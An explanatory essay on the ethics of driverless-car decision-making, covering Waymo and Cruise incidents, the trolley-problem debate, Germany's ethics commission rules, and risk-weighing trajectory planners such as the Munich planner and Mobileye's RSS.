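Emergency crews often need drivers to break ordinary traffic rules, such as by reversing or following a hand signal through a red light. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, wrote to developers on 8 July 2026 that driverless cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. He also complained that the cars missed or mishandled flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026). Axios interprets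 the letter as aimed at Waymo.

Missing a flare is a perception failure, but a car that blocks an ambulance may have recognised it and stopped as a precaution while still in its way. Waymo's cars caused a similar obstruction when they stopped in the street during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025.

The school-bus fault shows why this is hard to fix. Waymo instructs its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, to prevent the obstruction that Morrison describes, but the same instruction led cars to drive past children getting off a bus. Strengthening it might free more ambulances but also move more cars that should stay still, so adjusting that one weight cannot solve both problems. The system has to work out whether the crew wants the car to clear the way, stay back or stop where it is, which an experienced driver mostly infers from context.

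### Caution outside a school

The Santa Monica collision of 23 January 2026 comes closest to a pure judgement call. The NTSB reports no speeding, and Waymo says its system detected the child as soon as she began to emerge.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reconstructs the scene from video. At about 8:30 in the morning, a Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school and turned, now empty, into 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and a large SUV ahead. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked but struck her near its right headlight when she had almost got past it. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

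Waymo says the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. It also says that, under its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, as Blad reports. Energy rises with the square of speed, so an impact at 14 mph carries $(14/6)^2 \approx 5.4$ times as much energy as one at 6 mph, which can make a large difference to a child's injuries.

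A human reference model of this kind simulates a driver who is sober, awake and watching the road, which is a higher standard than the average driver. It estimates how long that driver would take to react once the danger came into view, then calculates how much the car would slow down. Waymo's figure is plausible. If the car and the human both braked at 8 metres per second squared, the difference between 6 and 14 mph would mean the car started braking about a quarter of a second earlier, and software can easily react that much faster than a person.

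However, the comparison assumes a human driver already travelling at 17 mph in the same situation, so it measures reactions but not the choice of speed. NHTSA addressed that choice in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby.

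A short calculation shows how much the choice mattered. A car that brakes at a steady rate $a$ over a distance $d$ slows from $v_0$ to $v$ according to:

$$v^2 = v_0^2 - 2ad$$

Braking from 17 to 6 mph gives $2ad = 17^2 - 6^2 = 253$, in miles per hour squared. The table applies the same braking over the same distance to other starting speeds.

| Speed before braking | Speed at impact | Impact energy compared with the actual crash |
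|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | Stops before reaching her | None |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 1 |
| 20 mph | 12 mph | 4 times |
| 25 mph | 19 mph | 10 times |

The car would have avoided the girl at any starting speed below about 15.9 mph. The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier, or roughly two seconds' travel. The calculation assumes that the brakes took effect at the same distance from the girl whatever the car's speed. A faster car travels further before its brakes take effect, so the real differences would be somewhat larger. A slower car would also have been further back when she ran out.

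In Waymo's defence, the car was driving 8 mph below the limit. Riggs, an academic at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster car would have done much more harm (*Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*). That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a typical driver would have done better.

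There seems to be a strong case that a careful driver would have gone slower than 17 mph, although the posted limit did not require it. Children were getting out of a line of cars outside a school, and the cars hid part of the road. Slowing to 12 mph over 100 metres would have added about five and a half seconds to the trip. Hindsight makes the slower speed look obvious, but the same cues are visible outside many schools every morning, and the delay would be small on any of those streets.

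The NTSB still labels its account preliminary and has not determined a probable cause. Reuters' 9 November article mentions the NHTSA investigation but gives no outcome.

### Moving after a crash

The most harmful decision in these cases came after a collision. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, which braked but ran over her and stopped. The Cruise car then pulled towards the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

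The engineering firm Exponent investigated the crash for Cruise, which published the analysis in January 2024. Exponent found that the software lost track of the woman after the impact and misclassified the crash as a collision with the side of the car. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after such a collision, so the car did. According to Exponent, an attentive human driver would have known that something serious had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

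The car's perception failed first, and its software then followed a rule that didn't fit the situation. Pulling over after a minor bump is normally a reasonable way to reach a minimal risk condition, because it protects both the passengers and the traffic behind. But the software lacked a way to handle its own uncertainty. It had detected a person in front of the car a moment earlier and could no longer locate her, which is a good reason to stay still even if the collision looks minor.

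That principle is simple enough to write down as a rule, and Cruise did so in November 2023, when it recalled its software so that the cars would stay put after a crash like this one. Companies often turn a judgement call into a rule after it has gone wrong. This works for situations that recur in much the same form, but does little for those nobody has anticipated.

California suspended Cruise's permits that October after deciding that the company's cars could not operate safely without a human driver. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that its report to NHTSA had left out the dragging.

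### What incident reports can establish

Incident reports are good at showing how a failure happens. For example, they can show that an instruction to be considerate to buses could lead a car to pass one, which nobody could learn from an injury rate. A single well-documented event can also be strong evidence about a whole fleet, because the cars share their software, whereas one human driver passing a school bus is very weak evidence about other drivers. In its recall reports on school buses, floods and construction zones, Waymo put the share of affected cars with the defect at 100%.

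Reports are a much poorer guide to how often failures happen. In June 2026 CNN found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres, including running red lights and driving into crime scenes. Waymo replied that the incidents were largely isolated, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. If, to take an invented example, there were 300 such incidents in 100 million miles, that would be about one every 330,000 miles, or one every 25 years for someone who drives 13,000 miles a year. A critic could cite the 300 incidents and Waymo the 25 years, and both would be right. Nobody keeps a matching count for human drivers, and many incidents involving robotaxis or human drivers are never filmed.

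The public record also depends on how incidents are recorded and who reports them. Austin's school buses carry cameras, while most flooded roads have none, which may partly explain why the record contains so many school-bus cases. Companies write many of the reports, and the Cruise case shows that a company can leave out the most important part of an incident.

None of these events was a collision dilemma. At the school buses and the flood, the cars could have waited. In Santa Monica, braking hard was clearly right once the girl appeared, and the dispute is about the car's speed before that. The Cruise car could have stayed where it had stopped. The closest to a dilemma was the Bay Area incident of 18 May, in which some cars may have crossed the cones to avoid another hazard, shifting the risk from ordinary traffic to road workers, but they could presumably have slowed down instead. Dilemmas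 may still go unnoticed, because reports seldom record what else a car could have done.

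## Arguments about unavoidable collisions

Collision dilemmas rarely appear in the incident records, but philosophers have written a great deal about them. In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Basl and Behrends say that the question of how to program cars for accidents has dominated public and academic discussion, receiving more attention than how the cars should deal with human drivers or who is responsible for a crash. This is partly because philosophers had already been debating the trolley problem for more than forty years when driverless cars reached public roads.

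### The trolley and tunnel problems

In 1967, the philosopher Philippa Foot described a runaway tram whose driver can stay on a track where he will kill five workmen or steer onto another where he will kill one. Most people think he may steer. Foot also considered a surgeon who could save five patients by killing one person for his organs. Most people think that would be wrong, although one person would again die instead of five. Foot argued that the cases differ because the driver has to kill someone either way, whereas the surgeon chooses between killing one person and letting five die, and the duty not to kill is stricter than the duty to help.

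Nyholm (2023) points out in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* that the *trolley problem*, strictly speaking, is the puzzle of why it is sometimes permissible to kill one person to save five and sometimes not. In discussions of self-driving cars, the name usually just means a forced choice between victims.

Jason Millar's *tunnel problem*, from 2014, adapts the puzzle to a driverless car. The car is approaching a narrow tunnel on a single-lane mountain road when a child trips and falls in front of the entrance. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar asked how the car should react and who should decide. He compared the choice to an end-of-life decision, which doctors should not make on a patient's behalf, and concluded that passengers should be able to choose their car's settings. The comparison is weak in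 one respect, because a patient who refuses treatment risks only his own life, while the passenger's choice could kill the child. Nyholm (2018) reports in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* that the philosopher Patrick Lin called personal settings a "terrible idea", since some owners might choose theirs on racist grounds.

These cases appealed to people writing about cars because a manufacturer has to decide in advance. People will usually forgive a human driver who swerves badly, because the driver had only a fraction of a second to think. Engineers have years, and they can't hand the decision back to a person in the car, whose reactions are too slow. In 2016 Christoph von Hugo of Mercedes told an interviewer that the company's driverless cars would always put their occupants first. After a public outcry he took this back and said Mercedes had made no such decision. The Moral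 Machine, an online survey of millions of people, then made the dilemmas famous.

### Why critics think the dilemmas mislead

In 2016 Nyholm and his colleague Jilles Smids described three differences between trolley cases and real crashes. One is that the person in a trolley case makes a single choice on the spot, knowing a few simple facts, while designers, regulators and others together choose a policy that thousands of cars will follow in situations nobody has seen yet.

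Another difference is responsibility. When students ask whether they would go to prison for diverting the tram, teachers usually tell them to ignore the law, but designers have to consider it. Blame may also affect who should bear a risk. If a motorcyclist causes the danger by riding recklessly, it can seem fair for him to bear more of the risk than a careful pedestrian. Nyholm credits Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm with this point.

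The third difference is uncertainty. The tram will certainly kill whoever is on the track, but a car can only estimate whether it will hit someone and how badly. Nyholm and Smids argued that reasoning about risks is a different kind of thinking from reasoning about known outcomes.

Other critics doubt that a car could face such a choice. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that a car travelling slowly enough to choose between victims could usually avoid the crash, and that one travelling too fast to avoid it would lack the control to choose. Rebecca Davnall's *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (2019) draws on vehicle dynamics to reach a similar conclusion, that the best response is always the most effective emergency stop the car can make.

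A rough calculation supports them at low speeds. A car with speed $v$ that brakes at a rate $a$ stops within $v^2/2a$. If it can accelerate sideways at the same rate, it covers a distance of $v\sqrt{2y/a}$ while swerving $y$ metres to one side. The two distances are equal when

$$v = 2\sqrt{2ay}$$

With $a$ at 8 metres per second squared and a swerve of two metres, that speed is about 25 mph. Below it, a car with room to swerve around someone also has room to stop. At 50 mph the car needs about 31 metres to stop but only 16 to swerve, so it could avoid a person who appears between 16 and 31 metres ahead by swerving but not by braking. Dilemmas therefore seem possible on fast roads. On a school street with a 25 mph limit, the dilemma of the fallen cyclist would arise only if a smaller swerve were enough to miss him.

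Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that even in the fast cases the car should swerve only if doing so puts no one else at risk. Lawlor thinks that people who would divert the tram should accept this too. This simple rule also makes the car easier for everyone else to predict.

In *Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day*, Himmelreich calls extreme situations "a distraction" from the hard questions that ordinary traffic raises. A car approaching a crossing with a poor view has to trade safety against delay. A human driver who gets this slightly wrong affects the people on one route, but a software setting affects every crossing the fleet passes. The Santa Monica collision fits this argument well because the dispute was about the car's speed before the girl appeared.

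Julian De Freitas and two colleagues objected on practical grounds, writing that improvements in safety were "utterly unlikely to come from considering trolley dilemmas". In a 2021 paper, *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Commonsense Tests for Automated Vehicles*, De Freitas and another group proposed testing a car's common sense as part of a test on the rules of the road. An examiner might block a lane with a van beside a solid line and watch whether the car waits, creeps forward or pulls straight out. A similar test using a school bus with its stop arm extended might well have exposed Waymo's 2025 fault before the software reached the road.

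### Keeling's defence of the dilemmas

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, grants for the sake of argument that automated cars will never face a trolley case. He compares the dilemmas to the ideal gas law, which describes a gas whose particles take up no space. No such gas exists, but the law still helps explain how pressure, volume and temperature are related in real gases. He argues that a simplified dilemma can similarly isolate one feature of an action and show whether it matters morally.

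De Freitas and his colleagues wrote that a driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm. Keeling uses an invented case to test the claim that only harm matters. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the car brakes, the motorcycle will hit the crowd and kill them. If the car accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill him and save them. A car designed only to minimise harm would have to hit him. Keeling thinks braking is permissible, because doing harm is different from allowing it.

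The comparison with physics makes the method look stronger than it is. Physicists can measure how closely a real gas follows the ideal law, but nobody can check a moral intuition that way, and a committed utilitarian could accept that the car should ram the motorcyclist. Still, anyone who wants cars to minimise harm has to either accept the ramming or explain why it would be wrong.

On uncertainty, Keeling uses the standard theory of decisions under risk. It recommends the action $a$ with the highest expected value:

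$$\sum_i p_i\, u(a, w_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the world is in state $w_i$, such as a pedestrian stepping out, and $u$ is the moral value of the outcome if the car takes action $a$ in that state. Trolley cases are meant to help work out what $u$ should include, which a designer needs to know whether or not the outcomes are certain. They give no information about the probabilities.

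This answers most of the objection from uncertainty, though some moral questions arise only when outcomes are uncertain. Nearly everyone accepts that people may drive to the shops, even though this puts strangers at a tiny risk of death, but nobody accepts killing a stranger to get there. A case in which every death is certain cannot show how small a risk must be to be acceptable to impose, or whether the person at risk must benefit in return.

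Keeling can answer the objection about responsibility more easily. He agrees that trolley cases leave out blame and the special duties a company may owe its passengers, so they cannot provide the whole answer. But the difference between killing and letting die can still matter, even though blame matters too.

Another objection is that modern driving software learns from examples, so engineers have nowhere to insert a philosopher's rule. Keeling concedes that this objection works against people who want to feed dilemmas into an algorithm. Derek Leben, for instance, proposed that the car should choose the action that gives the person in most danger the best chance of survival. His proposal assumes that the car knows how many people are involved and what each one's chances are. Keeling replies that an account of what makes an action right need not be a procedure for the car to follow. Engineers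 can use it when they set rewards, choose training examples and review what the car did. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* similarly argues that using dilemmas to validate an algorithm misapplies them, but that they have other proper uses in machine ethics.

Himmelreich's last objection, a political one, is that people disagree about morality, so a society should settle these questions by compromise rather than by finding the correct principle. Keeling accepts that the public has to be able to live with the result, but denies that this is enough, because a majority could endorse an immoral rule. The two positions may be closer than they sound, since a society that has to reach a compromise still needs reasons to argue about, and the dilemmas can supply some.

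### A cyclist and an oncoming lorry

According to Nyholm, the transport researcher Noah Goodall has urged people to think about risk management instead of trolley problems, though he values the dilemmas as a way to stress-test ideas. A car distributes risk whenever it chooses a position on the road, even when nothing goes wrong.

Suppose a driverless car is overtaking a cyclist as a lorry approaches in the other lane. Moving away from the cyclist takes the car closer to the lorry. The table gives invented risks of death for each gap the car could leave between itself and the cyclist. It leaves out the lorry driver, who faces almost no risk high up in a heavy cab.

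| Gap to cyclist | Cyclist deaths per 100 million passes | Passenger deaths per 100 million passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 40 | 1 | 41 |
| 1.3 m | 18 | 3 | 21 |
| 1.6 m | 12 | 11 | 23 |
| 1.9 m | 8 | 24 | 32 |

A car that put its passenger first would leave 1.0 metre when passing a cyclist, and one that put the cyclist first would leave 1.9 metres. A car that minimised deaths would leave 1.3 metres, and one that minimised the larger of the two people's risks would leave 1.6 metres. All four distances satisfy a legal minimum such as the three feet that many American states require.

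The choice between passing a cyclist at 1.3 or 1.6 metres is a trolley problem spread over many trips. In every 100 million passes, the wider gap saves six cyclists but leads to the deaths of eight passengers. On any one pass, the choice changes the risk to the passenger or the cyclist by less than one in ten million, so neither would notice it. If 3,000 cars each passed 20 cyclists a day, they would reach 100 million passes in about four and a half years.

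The car could also wait behind the cyclist until the lorry has gone, an option the table leaves out. Suppose that takes ten seconds and cuts the total to three deaths per 100 million passes. Over that many passes, the passengers would spend about 32 years waiting, and 18 fewer people would die than with the safest pass. If each of those people would have lived another 40 years, waiting saves 720 years of life and is clearly better. On a road with a steady stream of lorries, the car might have to follow the cyclist for several minutes, and the choice would be much less clear.

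### Whether moral judgement can be written as rules

Some philosophers doubt that anyone could write a complete set of moral rules for a machine. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser made this argument about autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) explains that they were dissatisfied with existing objections, many of which depended on faults that better technology could fix and applied equally to driverless cars.

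Their first argument is that morality is *uncodifiable*, meaning that no list of rules could tell someone with no moral sense what to do in every case. Waymo's rule against holding up buses needs an exception for stopped school buses, and that exception may need its own exception if a police officer is waving traffic past. A sensible person can see when an exception applies without a list. If a computer can only follow rules, it will sometimes make moral mistakes, however good its sensors are.

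This is a strong argument against writing all the rules by hand, but a weaker one against software that learns from examples, as people partly do. Such software still runs on instructions, but these describe arithmetic on millions of numbers, and it can respond to a school bus without anyone writing a rule about school buses. It can still learn the wrong lesson, as the simulated cars in Tartu did when they learned to swing into the oncoming lane to avoid a painted line.

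A driving system also doesn't need a complete moral code. Cruise's rule about staying put after a serious collision can be good even if nobody could write a rule for every emergency. People also make mistakes when they apply a morality that can't be fully written down as rules. A machine that makes some moral mistakes could still make fewer harmful decisions overall than the drivers it replaces.

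Purves and colleagues therefore add a second argument, which would apply even to a machine that made no mistakes. They imagine a sociopathic soldier who kills only legitimate targets but is not influenced by moral considerations. They think a policy of sending such people to war would be wrong, and that an autonomous weapon is like this soldier in being unmoved by moral considerations. It could have moral performance but never moral competence. They treat this as a serious reason against using such weapons, though other considerations could outweigh it, for example if the weapons made significantly fewer mistakes than human soldiers.

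The argument is weaker for cars, because their purpose is to carry people without killing anyone. People accept airbags, which don't act for the right reasons either. The people who design and approve a car do act for reasons, and an essay on AI4Europe (2021) contends that the ethics of machines should be aimed at designers and users because the idea of an ethical machine is confused. Designers can't foresee every case, but doctors who write a hospital's emergency protocol have the same limitation.

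Moral competence still matters in practice. A person who slows down outside a school because children might run out will probably also slow down outside a playground, but a system that has learned to slow down at a particular sign may not. Both would pass a test on streets with the sign.

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith draws a related distinction between *reckoning* and *judgement* in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). For Smith, reckoning is the calculation and pattern processing that computers do well. Judgement also requires a commitment to getting things right about the world and some care about what happens in it. Someone with judgement knows that the world may differ from their picture of it. The Cruise car's software did not account for this after it lost track of the woman it had hit.

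However, engineers could build part of what Smith describes, since they can program a car to stay still when its data are uncertain. If judgement only means handling such cases well, tests can measure how much of it a system has. If it also requires caring, a perfect driving record would not prove that a car had judgement, and a city deciding whether to license the car would have little need to know whether it cared. Smith thought that the systems of his time lacked judgement, which leaves open what later ones might do.

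### Germany's ethics commission

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German government published 20 rules for automated and connected driving. *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, quotes the commission's opening principles, which start from overall safety and hold that the state should license automated systems only if they can be expected to at least reduce harm. The commission also wanted manufacturers to prevent dilemmas from arising, and to put human life ahead of animals and property.

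The commission concluded that a genuine choice between one life and another depends on the particular situation, including how the people involved behave, so engineers cannot standardise such decisions or program them in a way that is "ethically unquestionable". It based this partly on how German law treats human drivers. A driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may decide afterwards that he was not to blame. The court can consider his circumstances, whereas a programmer would have to give a general permission to kill in advance.

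The commission did say that, in an unavoidable accident, the software must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It must also not weigh victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". People who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who don't. Germany later made some of these rules binding by statute.

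The rule against weighing victims seems to conflict with the permission to reduce injuries. The usual way to reconcile them is to look at when the choice is made. Before a trip, nobody knows who will be in danger, so a setting that reduces injuries can lower everyone's risk. Once the car has identified two people and has to hit one, choosing between them sacrifices a particular person. The case of the cyclist and the lorry falls between these two, because the designer doesn't know who will be involved but knows that one will be on a bicycle and the other in a car. The commission acknowledged that it had not fully resolved its discussion of such trade-offs.

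If designers decline to program a car's response to a dilemma, the car will still do something. A policy of always braking in lane, whoever is ahead, avoids ranking people, but some people will die who would have been saved by a swerve. That policy is defensible, and the designers are as responsible for it as for any other.

### What argument leaves to evidence

Argument can show that a position is inconsistent, such as wanting cars to minimise harm while refusing to let one ram the skidding motorcyclist, and can give good grounds for ignoring a person's age. Crash data, simulation and experiments are needed to establish how often dilemmas occur, whether learned software copes with unfamiliar cases, and how much danger a cyclist faces at 1.3 metres.

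Better evidence can also make a moral disagreement matter less. Suppose the designers in the lorry example decide that a cyclist's death should count for more than a passenger's, because the car creates most of the danger. With the invented figures, 1.6 metres is the best gap for anyone who gives a cyclist's death between about 1.3 and 3.25 times the weight of a passenger's. People who disagree within that range would choose the same gap, but they can't know that until somebody has measured the risks.

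## Driving software that weighs risks to different people

Driving software can compute which gap to choose between a cyclist and an oncoming lorry by estimating the risk to each person on every path the car might take. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) present such a planner in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. They developed it at the Technical University of Munich and published the code.

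Ten times a second, the planner generates possible paths for the next two seconds. It estimates the risk each path poses to every road user it has detected and sets aside the paths that are too dangerous. It then chooses the remaining path with the best combined score for risk, progress and comfort, so a quicker trip can outweigh a small increase in risk.

### Probability times harm

The planner defines the risk to a person as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do:

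$$R = p \times H$$

A person's risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 for no injury to 1 for the worst possible. If the car has a 2% chance of hitting a cyclist and the collision would do harm of 0.5, the cyclist's risk is 0.01. Krügel (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, surveyed people about such cases and found that they cared about both probability and harm. A car that only tried to avoid collisions, treating a bump and a fatal impact alike, would not match their preferences.

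To estimate the probability, a neural network predicts where each road user will be, as a spread of possible positions, and the planner calculates how much of that spread the car would overlap. To estimate the harm, the team fitted a curve to American crash records. It gives the chance of a serious injury, which depends mainly on how much the collision would change a person's speed:

$$\Delta v_A = \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{1 + m_A/m_B}$$

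Here $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the masses of the two road users, A and B, and $v_{\text{rel}}$ is their speed relative to each other, which depends on their speeds and the angle at which they collide. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by 9.4 metres per second and the car's by 0.6. The team also fitted a separate, higher curve for people with no vehicle around them. The planner therefore predicts far more harm to the cyclist than to its own passenger, without any rule that favours cyclists.

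Crash records can introduce unintended values into driving software. In the American data, a blow to the driver's side of a car looks worse than one to the other side, because the passenger seat is often empty. A planner that used these figures directly would be biased towards hitting cars on the passenger's side, even when someone was sitting there. Geisslinger and his co-authors therefore treated the two sides as equal.

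The estimates are still rough. In his doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) points out that a car cannot detect how many people are in another vehicle or what safety equipment that vehicle has. The probabilities account for errors in predicting where others will go, but not for failures to detect them. They also tend to be too low, because part of the predicted spread of positions lies off the road, where no vehicle could be.

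### Five principles for comparing paths

The planner combines several principles because each can lead to bad choices on its own. Four of them contribute to the risk cost of a path:

$$J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - \frac{w_B}{n} J_R$$

Each $w$ is a weight, and $n$ is the number of road users.

| Principle | Term | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | $J_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i$ | Average risk per person |
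| Equality | $J_E$ = average of $\lvert R_i - R_j \rvert$ over all pairs | How unevenly the path spreads risk |
| Worst-off person | $J_M = (\max_i H_i)^{\gamma}$ | The worst harm a collision could do |
| Responsibility | $J_R = \sum_i r_i R_i$, with $0 \le r_i < 1$ | Risk to people who cause the danger |

A planner that used only the equality term would choose certain, maximum harm to two people over a slight risk to one of them, because the first outcome is perfectly equal. The worst-off term's weakness is that it ignores how likely the harm is. Harm scores are also much larger than risks, so the team raises them to a power, $\gamma$, to reduce the term to a similar size.

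The responsibility term gives less weight to the risk to someone who breaks a traffic rule, such as a cyclist who runs a red light. Geisslinger keeps $r_i$ below 1 because a higher value would reward the planner for endangering the rule-breaker. Responsibility is hard to judge, though, because a pedestrian who runs into the road may be careless or fleeing an attacker, and the car can't tell which.

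The fifth principle is a limit, the *maximum acceptable risk*. The planner must choose a path within this limit if one exists. If none exists, it ignores progress and comfort and minimises the risk cost. In one demonstration on a rural road with heavy oncoming traffic, the planner overtook a slow scooter when it had no limit but stayed behind it when the limit was one in ten million.

### Two paths past a cyclist

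Suppose the car can pass close to a cyclist or move further out, towards an oncoming lorry. Suppose also that the worst possible harm is the same on both paths, so the worst-off term makes no difference. The table gives invented risks in thousandths, so 10 means 0.010, and again leaves out the lorry driver.

| | Close to the cyclist | Further out |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 10 | 8 |
| Passenger's risk | 0 | 6 |
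| Average risk, $J_B$ | 5 | 7 |
| Difference in risk, $J_E$ | 10 | 2 |
| Cost with $w_B = 0.53$, $w_E = 0.12$ | 3.85 | 3.95 |
| Cost with all weights equal | 5.00 | 3.00 |

The first pair of weights comes from a survey Geisslinger conducted. The car passes close to the cyclist with those weights but moves farther away with equal weights.

Equal weights raise the two people's combined risk from 10 to 14 here, so they are less neutral than they may sound. The cyclist's risk falls by only 2, and the two risks become more equal mostly because the passenger's rises by 6. A limit of 9 on any one person's risk would also make the car move out, whatever the weights.

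Small errors in the estimates can matter as much as the weights. If the passenger's risk on the outer path were really 5 instead of 6, the survey weights would favour that path too.

The exponent $\gamma$ acts as another weight. Suppose slowing down would reduce the worst possible harm from 0.5 to 0.4. With $\gamma = 1$, the worst-off term would fall by 0.1, which is fifty times the difference in average risk between the two paths. With $\gamma = 10$, it would fall by less than 0.001.

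### Results in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of simulated road scenes. Some scenes reproduce recorded traffic, and others were designed by hand to be dangerous. They compared the ethical planner, with equal weights, against a standard planner that ignored risk and one that minimised only the car's own risk. The ethical planner shifted risk from pedestrians and cyclists to the car.

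Geisslinger repeated the comparison with the survey weights and tested three of the principles separately. The table shows the total harm score from all the simulated crashes, so one unit is roughly one expected serious injury.

| Planner | Car's own occupants | Pedestrians, cyclists and similar | People in other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Self-protective | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
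| Combined principles | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |

Most of the benefit came from considering risk at all. Even the self-protective planner caused only slightly more than half as much harm as the standard one, because avoiding a crash usually protects everyone involved.

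The combined planner more than halved the harm to pedestrians and cyclists compared with the self-protective planner, but it increased harm to people in other vehicles by about a third. Total harm fell by only 2%, so the choice between the two planners mainly affects who gets hurt.

The results give little support for combining the principles. Minimising total risk alone caused slightly less harm overall than combining them, and protected pedestrians and cyclists almost as well. The planner that considered only the worst possible harm did nearly as badly as the one that ignored risk. However, these figures come from few crashes, so differences of a few tenths could be due to chance.

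Adding a maximum acceptable risk of one in 100,000 made a bigger difference, cutting the combined planner's total from 15.21 to 12.00. A stricter limit of one in a million raised the total to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes the increase to the simulated traffic, which follows fixed paths and will run into a car that slows down.

In the simulation, only the planner could act to avoid a crash, so the responsibility term couldn't be tested. Real drivers would usually brake, so the simulation can also exaggerate the danger of caution. The scenarios are much harder than ordinary driving, and the winning planners in a 2023 competition on the same platform solved no more than half of them.

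The paths of the self-protective and combined planners look almost the same in any one scene, and the difference shows up only across many scenes. But in some scenes, the paths favoured under the separate principles were on average more than 10 metres apart after two seconds. Testers could use such scenes to find out which values are built into a planner.

TUM (2023) announced that the software would next drive a research vehicle called EDGAR on real roads. Geisslinger's dissertation, which he submitted that October, covers only simulation.

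### Risk from other road users' point of view

An automated car may calculate that it has left enough room to cut in ahead of another driver, but that driver may not have expected the move. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, built a planner that estimates the risk from both the car's perspective and the other road user's. It assigns a higher risk to road users who are less able to predict what the car will do, such as a driver whose blind spot the car is in.

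The study covered 683 simulated scenarios, mostly at T-junctions. A setting that balanced the car's risk against other people's reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8% to 22%, compared with a setting that considered only the car's risk. It also raised the car's own risk by 7% to 9%. A setting that considered only other people's risk did worst overall, because it put the car in much more danger.

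The balanced planner also adjusted how assertively it drove. In one merging scene, it accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, and otherwise slowed down and took a larger gap.

Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise the Munich planner for treating risk as the same from both sides. They are right that it ignores how well others can predict the car. But its formula does allow for differences in harm, predicting more for a cyclist than for the car's passenger.

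The researchers set other drivers' uncertainty in their planner by hand, at low, moderate or high, but a real car would have to work out whether each driver had noticed it. Their measure also counts surprise as risk. Surprise can cause a crash, but drivers can also be startled without being in danger, and someone has to decide how much delay is worth accepting to avoid startling them.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

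Another approach gives the car fixed duties instead of weighing one person's risk against another's. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli driving-technology company, proposed *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). One duty is to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop safely even if it brakes as hard as it can:

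$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

The rear car travels at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at $a$ during its response time $\rho$ and then brakes at only $b_{\min}$, while the front car brakes at $b_{\max}$. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance.

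Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, about 34 mph. With a response time of half a second, acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking of 4 for the rear car and 8 for the front car, the minimum gap is about 26 metres. If the rear car can reliably brake at 6, the gap falls to 15 metres.

Engineers and regulators can check whether a car kept this distance much more easily than whether it weighed everyone's risk correctly. But someone still has to choose the numbers behind that distance, such as how hard the car in front might brake. Assuming harder braking makes following safer but leaves room for fewer cars on the road. RSS also requires cars to be cautious where something blocks the view, but the safe speed past the school vans depends on how fast its designers assume a hidden child might run out.

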